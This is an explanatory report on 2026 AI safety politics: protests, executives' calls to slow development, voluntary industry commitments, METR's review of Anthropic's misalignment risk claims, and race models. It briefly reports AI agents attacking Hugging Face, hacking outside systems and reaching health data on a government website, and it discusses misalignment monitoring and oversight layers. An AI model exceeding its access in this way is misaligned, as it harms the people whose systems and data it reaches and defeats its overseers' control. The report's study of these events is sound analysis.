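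A second San Francisco march, on 11 July, drew about 400 people by the higher estimate, while Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, put the crowd in the low hundreds. By then Anthropic had come closer to the demand. Its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, had written that if systems existed to verify a slowdown, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. The organisers reasonably replied that this was an expectation and not a commitment, but no frontier developer has come closer to their wording. The marchers may not have brought the statement about, since Anthropic's staff and executives had their own reasons to want the option to slow down.

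### The statements of 12 September 2026

The statements followed a week of public warnings from inside AI companies. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon's account of the danger. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, arguing that China would not join one, Axios reported.

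Then, on Saturday 12 September, the heads of four rival developers endorsed slower development over nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay. An hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, quoted it and wrote "Dario is right." At 12.30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In an interview released that day, he also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. At 7 p.m. Hassabis, who now chairs Google DeepMind, said that the essay's direction was correct but the details needed work.

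Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for a change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

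The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. The evaluators check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
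3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with some way to verify compliance.

Amodei thought that even one or two extra years spent on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. But he argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would pull ahead during a longer delay.

Other executives objected within days. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that every company already had the responsibility, incentive and ability to train its models safely at its own pace. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that market forces were enough and that "we don't need any new laws", according to Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, saw self-interest in leading companies asking everyone else to slow down, and the French developer Mistral accused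 them of using fear to "consolidate their market position". Forsdick (2026), in *'Our industry sees the risks and is concerned'*, reports both criticisms, and also that Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September.

### What did the executives promise?

Most of the executives endorsed an idea without committing their companies to anything. Only two developers made a firm promise, which was to give evaluators access, with offices, badges and company laptops. Amodei said that Anthropic would do this without waiting for anyone else. Altman wrote in a post that "we will do the same" (quoted in Day, 2026, *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*). The table sets out the positions as Huamani and Berkowitz reported them in the days after the essay.

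| Executive | Evaluators inside the company | Slower development across the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Promised | Proposed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Promised | Endorsed |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | No promise reported | Endorsed |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | No promise reported | Endorsed in outline |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Liked the idea | Welcomed, if a few companies don't control it |
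| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | No promise reported | Rejected |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | No promise reported | Rejected |

Musk wanted AI companies to spend a week or two testing each other's new models, since rivals have the skill to find faults and a reason to report them. Hassabis had proposed a standards body modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers, and the industry would probably have to fund it. Neither idea binds a company until others join in.

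The word "pacing" was also vague. Amodei wrote that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety work has costs. Neither gave a rate, a date or a level of capability. A developer could therefore claim to be pacing itself at almost any speed, and outsiders could not disprove this because they don't know how fast it would otherwise have gone.

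No chief executive appears to have made the promise the marchers wanted. Amodei returned to the subject on 6 December, writing that the United States should not pause AI development unless China did too. He called the chance of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) describes the condition as a verifiable global freeze.

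The marchers want a chief executive to say "we will stop if everyone else stops". Amodei instead said that America should stop *only* if China stops, which rules out a pause by America alone and does not commit Anthropic to stopping if China does. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), he also doubted that a global halt would last, and preferred national regulation, controls on chip exports and limits on distillation, all of which are jobs for governments.

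### Why did the companies change their position?

#### Protest

The marches probably did little to bring about the September statements directly. The last big march was two months before the essay, and a few hundred people walking past an office do not threaten a company's revenue. A concession forced by the protesters should also resemble their demand, and the statements do so only in part. Stop the AI Race had asked for a pause checked by independent auditors. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, but the statements do not include the pause itself.

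Amodei doesn't mention campaigners in his own account. He writes that a slowdown "made little sense" when people proposed it in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. On this account, the argument for a pause became sound because the models changed. An executive has reason not to credit protesters, so the account isn't decisive. The marches may also have worked slowly, by making a pause easier for employees to discuss, but nobody has produced evidence for that, and it would be hard to find.

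#### Staff opinion

The case that staff pressure had an effect is better. In July, more than a thousand employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. Amodei's essay borrows the petition's name and links to its website. Altman wrote that the subject had been a primary topic of discussion inside OpenAI for weeks. Coxon resigned four days before the essay appeared, and Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, connects the two events. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, cautions that the essay isn't necessarily a direct response.

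Some of the staff who sign petitions are company leaders, though. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) include Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. When people this senior sign, the petition looks less like employees pressing their bosses than like some leaders saying what they already thought.

#### The summer's incidents

The incidents with AI agents fit the order of events best. The Hugging Face attack came first, in July. The petition followed, and Fortune (2026) reported that the attack appeared to have caused widespread alarm inside and outside the companies. By 30 July, Axios had written that a decade of safety warnings had never produced a reckoning this significant. In August, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development and said it would slow work on Astra because of cybersecurity concerns. All this happened before Coxon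 resigned or Congress took much notice. The Astra slowdown can't have lasted long, since the model was on sale by early September.

Incidents can't be the whole explanation, because Zuckerberg and Huang knew about the same ones and drew the opposite conclusion. It may matter whose agents misbehaved, since the two companies that promised access to evaluators were OpenAI, which had the serious breach, and Anthropic, where Amodei admitted to milder ones. An OpenAI agent also entered an Australian government website in June and reached health insurance data, but this was discovered later and became public only in the week of 23 September, so it played no part in the statements.

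#### The midterm elections

The statements came 52 days before the American midterm elections. Members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* that experts feared the chance to regulate would soon pass as the elections approached.

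This explains why four competitors spoke on the same Saturday better than it explains what they had come to believe. It also doesn't explain OpenAI's slowdown in August, which came too early. If the elections were the only motive, the executives should have lost interest after 3 November, but Amodei was still arguing for a global slowdown in December. That is weak evidence of another motive, because an executive risks little by repeating an argument whose main condition is unlikely to be met.

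#### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people could conclude that the companies were only after regulatory capture or were running an "election-season psyop". Regulatory capture means that companies bend regulation to serve themselves, for instance by making it too expensive for smaller rivals to compete. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya likewise accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

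The charge is plausible for Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. A slowdown that keeps companies in their current order benefits the leader. On the day the essay was published, Anthropic's policy chief also called for a national law that would let the government block unsafe models.

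The capture explanation fits the others less well. Musk had no obvious interest in freezing Anthropic's lead, although Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres. OpenAI had been working to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, as the New York legislator Alex Bores complained that same week. A company seeking capture would welcome costly rules that its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. Opposing those audits and then volunteering to accept evaluators looks more like an attempt to keep control of the terms of evaluation.

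Sacks's test is also ambiguous, because a company that fails to slow down alone may be insincere or may sincerely believe that its rivals would overtake it. The promise on evaluators is a fairer test, since a company can keep it on its own and keeping it exposes the company's conduct to outsiders. Making the promise, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, is easier than keeping it.

### Where the pressure went next

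After these statements, the protesters turned to governments. Amodei and Altman had said in effect that they wanted to slow down and needed the state's help, which made another march on their offices less useful. On 17 September, Stop the AI Race instead called on San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an emergency and enforce a pause within the city. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters. The low turnout is weak evidence about public support, because the group had organised the event in a few days and held it on a weekday morning.

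About two dozen people also gathered outside OpenAI on 20 October, as part of a walkout in 50 American cities. KQED reported that a new organisation, Irreplaceable, had organised the walkout. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded the group in August to press for federal laws on AI. Coalitions like this could give the AI safety movement the numbers it has lacked, although protesters outside OpenAI carried signs objecting to data centres' water use as well as to unelected technology companies.

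If fear of Congress helped produce the offer on evaluators, some of the credit for the best result so far belongs to people who were pressing Congress. Corporate campaigners can't arrange an incident or an election, but they can have a precise and modest demand ready for when one comes. Embedded evaluation was such a demand, because banking supervisors already worked this way and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, already existed to do the job. At quieter times, or with a demand as large as a pause, pressure on companies alone has so far produced only expressions of sympathy.

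## Do AI companies keep their voluntary commitments?

Frontier developers have kept some of their voluntary commitments, mainly those that cost little or help to sell the product. Outsiders can't be sure whether the companies kept many of the others, because the companies seldom promised to provide evidence that they had. Two sets of commitments, from 2023 and 2024, are old enough to judge. A third, which six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, has some of the same faults as the first.

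### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to Joe Biden's administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). xAI was not among the sixteen.

In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models' abilities and safety, study AI's risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. They intended to follow these commitments until regulations on substantially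 the same issues came into force.

The commitments covered fewer models than they seemed to. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so it did not cover a new model that only matched GPT-4. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They counted only evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers separately scored 16 companies on every question. They disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, partly because the commitments were vague, and the whole team settled the disagreements.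 Campaigners will struggle to prove that a company has broken a promise if trained researchers disagree this often over the same documents.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. Some of those ten hardly develop their own models, so several of the commitments did not fit them well. The average therefore understates how well the companies closest to the frontier did, although it excludes xAI.

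The scores for individual promises are more informative than the totals. For each promise, the table gives the number of the sixteen companies for which Wang and colleagues found enough public evidence.

| Promise | Companies |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report what the model should not be used for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
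| Use a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for every kind of risk on the list | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams resources or authority | 2 |
| Detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company reports what its models can do, which also advertises them. Every company also earned the point for joining a forum, because membership of a government-run consortium was enough. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models directly, and they were also the only two that had red-teamed for all the listed risks.

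The worst result was for protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights has the model and can try to remove its safeguards. Companies averaged 17% on this commitment. Eleven of them scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and none scored higher than the 67% of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but its own counts of companies rule that out.)

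The best result, 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because companies that make no such models passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%, still higher than the result for any other commitment.

### What a score based on disclosure can miss

A company may have kept its commitments better than its score indicates, because Wang and colleagues counted silence as failure. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A developer might protect its model weights very well but keep the details private for safety. The 17% therefore measures how much companies disclosed about their security, and their actual security could be much better. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that for each question on the subject, at least one company had published an answer, so the others could probably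 say more without helping an attacker.

The second-lowest score, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Secrecy is a weaker excuse here, because people won't report flaws for a reward they haven't heard of, so a company that hides its scheme has hardly kept its promise.

A score can also overstate how well a company kept its commitments, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even where other conduct worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. Published policies also earned credit whether or not staff followed them, since the researchers could not observe what happened inside the companies.

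The scores also do not show that the commitments changed anything. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed in September averaged 45%, though both groups had at least 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were already a better fit for the first group's business. If so, some of the apparent compliance would have happened anyway, and a campaign does not reduce risk by winning a promise to do what a company would have done without it.

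In 2024 a reporter for *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. Their answers showed progress on red-teaming and watermarking but much less on sharing information and public reporting. Wang and colleagues later found a similar pattern using a different method, which makes it less likely that their low scores are just a product of how they searched. Neither assessment covers the models and security breaches of 2025 and 2026.

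### The Seoul frameworks

The Seoul commitments, which sixteen companies signed in May 2024, were much easier to check. Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The companies also promised to define the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

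The deadline worked fairly well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before the Paris summit. xAI produced only a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took six months to publish it.

The frameworks were poor. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the twelve published by then, using 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. France's Mistral and China's Zhipu had both signed in Seoul, but neither had a framework among the twelve. The companies with frameworks generally did not say what level of capability would make them pause development. Without that, it is hard to see how anyone could tell that a company had broken the most important of the Seoul promises.

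Those grades are a year old, and companies have revised their frameworks since. A revision can weaken a framework, because a company can avoid breaking a promise by removing it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish a framework, so for them this part of the Seoul promise is no longer voluntary.

### The accord of September 2026

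On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump signed a new set of voluntary commitments with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The document goes by two names. Mascellino calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as do Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Super intelligence is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the title doesn't refer to machines that surpass people. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, as does Londono (2026) in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Duball and Mascellino describe the same White House meeting, six signatories and four points, so the two names almost certainly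 refer to one document.

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the wording that The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) quotes.
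2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the arrangement, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The fourth layer addresses a real weakness in internal checks, which are of little use if warnings go no further than the executives who are in a hurry to release a model. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee that heard directly from the safety staff would at least have known about the warnings.

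But the accord's terms are loose. Its key verb is "should", although the signatories committed to the measures whether or not they become law. Breaches carry no penalty, and Trump called the accord only "morally binding". Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the accord names no auditors. It also doesn't require companies to publish what their auditors find. A developer could hire a consultancy to examine one control for a week, send the results to its board and truthfully report that an independent outsider had assessed it. Wang and colleagues had identified the same flaw in the 2023 commitments, which included no way to monitor what companies did or to tell the public.

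Trump seemed doubtful that outside checks could work, saying that the models are very complex and that it is hard for anyone to come in and examine them. He expected the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA to deal with developers or users who did wrong. Duball notes that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission. That agency normally acts against companies that deceive the public, so it is the most likely to pursue a developer that falsely claimed to have kept the accord.

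The accord increased the number of companies that accept outside scrutiny in principle. Earlier that month, only Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit evaluators. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia then agreed to independent assessment too, although the chief executives of two of them had just rejected any slowdown. Their commitment is much weaker than the earlier promise, because an auditor who visits when invited will learn less than an evaluator who works inside the company. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

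Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but said it left other questions unanswered. Amodei and Zuckerberg described it as a start.

### What have the signatories done since?

The signatories disagree about what an outside audit is. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five companies, four of which had signed the accord. Anthropic gives the most detail on keeping assessors independent and would assign them to companies at random, so that no developer could pick a lenient one. Google prefers annual audits by established audit firms, which would at first check mainly whether a company had followed its own stated process, so a developer that followed a bad process would pass.

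OpenAI wants every state AI law to require independent audits, which is surprising because a New York legislator accused it in September of working against such requirements. Meta's statement doesn't mention external audits, although Zuckerberg signed an accord that calls for them. These positions concern what the rules should be and don't show whether any of the four companies has hired an auditor.

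An industry body might eventually supply the auditors that the accord leaves unnamed. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one in September that would test advanced models before deployment. Those talks began after Hassabis proposed the idea in July, so neither the accord nor September's public statements prompted them. The accord also commits its signatories to regular meetings on safety standards. A body that the companies design and pay for would be more consistent than six separate arrangements, but it would need some protection against favoring its funders.

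Anthropic and OpenAI's promise about embedded evaluators is a better test of good faith than the accord because it is more concrete. It is not yet publicly clear whether any evaluators have started work at either company, who they are or what they may see. Three months is a short time to recruit people, clear them for access to trade secrets and agree on what they can publish. But it is long enough for a frontier developer to release another model, so the delay matters even if it has an innocent explanation.

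#### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic has let outsiders examine some of its safety claims. On 20 October 2026 METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their makers did not intend. METR examined the argument for this claim, including examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

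METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. METR gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The withheld examples also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

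Anthropic would do very well on a checklist. It assessed the risk, published its reasoning and showed an independent evaluator more than it showed the public, which is close to what the accord's third layer calls for. But it did not demonstrate that its models were safe, and perhaps no developer could at present. The reassurance METR offered will also weaken as models improve, because it rests mostly on what they can't yet do.

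The withheld examples affect how much to trust any score based on disclosure. Wang and colleagues could read only what companies chose to publish, and in this case a reviewer who saw more thought less of the company's monitoring. One review can't show that this is typical, but it gives reason to doubt that undisclosed practices are generally better than public ones.

### Which promises do companies keep?

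The best predictor of whether a company keeps a commitment seems to be whether it wanted to do the thing anyway. All sixteen signatories of the 2023 commitments described their models' capabilities, but hardly any could show that they had done the things that don't attract customers. The form of the promise also appears to matter, although the evidence comes from a few cases and nobody has tested this by having similar companies make different promises.

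Specific wording helps because it leaves less to argue about. A commitment to "advancing privacy" is almost impossible to break, and even the Seoul commitments were loose enough for Google to maintain that it had kept them with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But specific wording doesn't ensure that companies comply. Half the companies scored zero on the very specific commitment to set up a reward for people who report flaws.

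Deadlines also help. Several companies that had gone months without a framework published one just before the Paris summit, and the deadline made it obvious that xAI was late. Companies can still miss a deadline, as some food companies did with their 2025 target date for cage-free eggs, but campaigners at least know when to start complaining.

Outside checks add the most where a company could satisfy the wording of a commitment just by producing a document. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report within about six months of making a promise, explaining what they did about each part of it and what they would have done anyway. That would work for red-teaming or rewards for reporting flaws, and it is a modest enough demand for a corporate campaign to win. Evidence about how a company protects its model weights has to stay secret, so a public report wouldn't work there. Someone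 would have to inspect the company in private and be free to tell the public whether it passed. A developer can agree to such inspections, but it can also end them when the findings become embarrassing, so campaigners have more reason to press a government to give inspectors a legal right of entry.

The equivalent demand for embedded evaluators is that Anthropic and OpenAI publish the evaluators' names, their start date, what they can see, and a guarantee that they can report a problem without the company's permission.

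## Why does competition limit what a company will promise?

An executive can believe that slower AI development would be safer for everyone and still refuse to slow down. The company alone would bear the losses from the delay, while everyone would share the benefit, including rivals who might take its customers. If those rivals kept going at full speed, the danger might barely decrease. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all held back, but anyone who holds back alone loses.

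### A race between two companies

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, each decide whether to race or slow down without knowing what the other will do. The scores in the table are invented, and a higher score means a better outcome for that company, counting both its profits and the danger it faces.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
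| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to slow down doesn't solve it, because each still gains a point by breaking the promise.

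Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2. This could happen if executives came to think that a company that raced ahead would probably lose control of its model. If B slows down, A now gets 3 by slowing down and 2 by racing, so it prefers to slow down. If B races, A still prefers to race. A's best choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. If *p* is the chance that B slows down, A expects 3*p* from slowing down and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Slowing down is better when *p* is above one half. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

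A conditional pause can work in a stag hunt. If A promises to stop only if B credibly stops, A avoids the score of 0 that comes from stopping alone. Once both have stopped, neither gains by starting again. In a prisoner's dilemma, A can easily make the same promise, but B has trouble believing it because B knows A would do better by breaking it.

Verification also works differently in the two games. In a stag hunt, A wants to slow down if B does, so even imperfect evidence that B will slow down is enough if it raises *p* above one half. In a prisoner's dilemma, A still has a reason to race after seeing proof that B has slowed down, so verification helps only if cheating has consequences, such as a fine. If the fine for racing is worth more than 1 point, slowing down becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Governments can impose fines, but companies can't fine each other unless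 they sign an enforceable contract.

The other possible consequence is that the rival starts racing again. Suppose a cheater gets 4 points until inspectors catch it, after which both companies race and get 1. If the inspectors take a fraction *d* of the period to catch it, the cheater averages 4*d* + (1 − *d*), or 1 + 3*d*. Keeping the agreement gives 3 points, so cheating is worse as long as *d* is below two-thirds. Even fairly slow inspectors could therefore deter cheating, but only if the honest company can catch up afterwards. If AI is already helping to build better AI, a few months of cheating might produce a lead that no rival could close.

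Nobody can measure the real scores, and they probably differ between companies. The executives who called for pacing in September talked as if racing alone had become unattractive, while Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang did not. If racing alone is worth 2 to A but 4 to B, B will race, and A will race too because it expects this. The least worried developer can therefore decide the outcome for all of them. Pressure on companies is most useful when most executives already fear winning the race and need reassurance about each other. When even one major developer would rather race alone, campaigners need someone who can penalize it for racing.

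### More companies and closer races

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between any number of teams. The model assigns each team a random level of capability, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 − *s*. A team's "enmity", *e*, is 0 if it is just as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, and 1 if it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

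When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader needs to worry only about the team in second place. If the leader is ahead by Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If it were any more cautious, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut precautions and overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%.

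Adding teams can make a race more dangerous because the leaders are usually closer together. If the teams' capabilities are spread evenly at random over some range, the average gap between the top two is a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five. The effect is strongest when a team gains more from cutting safety than from skill. Rules that drive smaller developers out might therefore make the race safer, though a large company trying to capture its regulators would also want people to believe this.

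The model's most surprising result is that risk rises as teams learn more about capabilities. Risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable anyone is, including themselves. It is higher when each team knows its own capability, and higher still when they all know each other's. This doesn't necessarily count against verifying safety agreements, because the teams in the model can't make agreements. When they learn how close their rivals are, they can respond only by cutting safety. Inspectors enforcing an agreement would mainly need to know what each company was doing, and they could report whether it was complying without telling rivals how capable its next AI system was.

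### The companies' own policies

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added a clause to OpenAI's frontier safety framework for cases where another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI wrote that it might then "adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

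Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew immediate criticism. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks, because once one dangerous system is on the market, a second adds less to the total danger than the first did. The condition therefore becomes easier to meet just as standards are falling. If every developer had such a clause, each could relax its safeguards a little in response to the one before. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause may not survive. But the company still used the framework on 1 September to rate Astra as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability (*Path to Astra*).

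Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy. The old policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, describes it as including a commitment to pause. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

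Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told *TIME*, in a remark that Semafor quoted, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also admitted that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the promise before rivals had forced it to choose between the promise and its competitive position.

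In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed not only competition but also a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Some of the strongest safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND describes its own highest standard of protection for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic would face this obstacle even without competitors, and a corporate campaign can't remove it.

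Anthropic's new policy contains promises that depend on rivals, but they are much narrower than a general conditional pause. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or double the rate of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at this level can make such a case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

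Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival. According to *Racing to the Precipice*, a developer is most tempted to cut its precautions in such a race. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it doesn't commit to doing so. It also concedes that it often won't know enough to tell which situation it is in.

Even so, Anthropic's promises to match careful rivals could raise standards, while OpenAI's clause reserving the right to respond to careless ones only allows standards to fall. A campaigner could reasonably ask every other developer for a version of Anthropic's promises, since they require little unless rivals behave well. But the February revision made such promises harder to believe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some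 have concluded that developers' safety promises are worthless. In a stag hunt, one broken promise can do lasting damage because cooperation depends on what each company expects of the others.

### The staff letter

Employees described the same problem in *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition whose website lists 1,171 signatories. They wrote that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone, and that the world has neither the technical nor the governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

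The AI workers who signed the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, as saying that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter. It was easy for them to endorse because it required nothing of either company.

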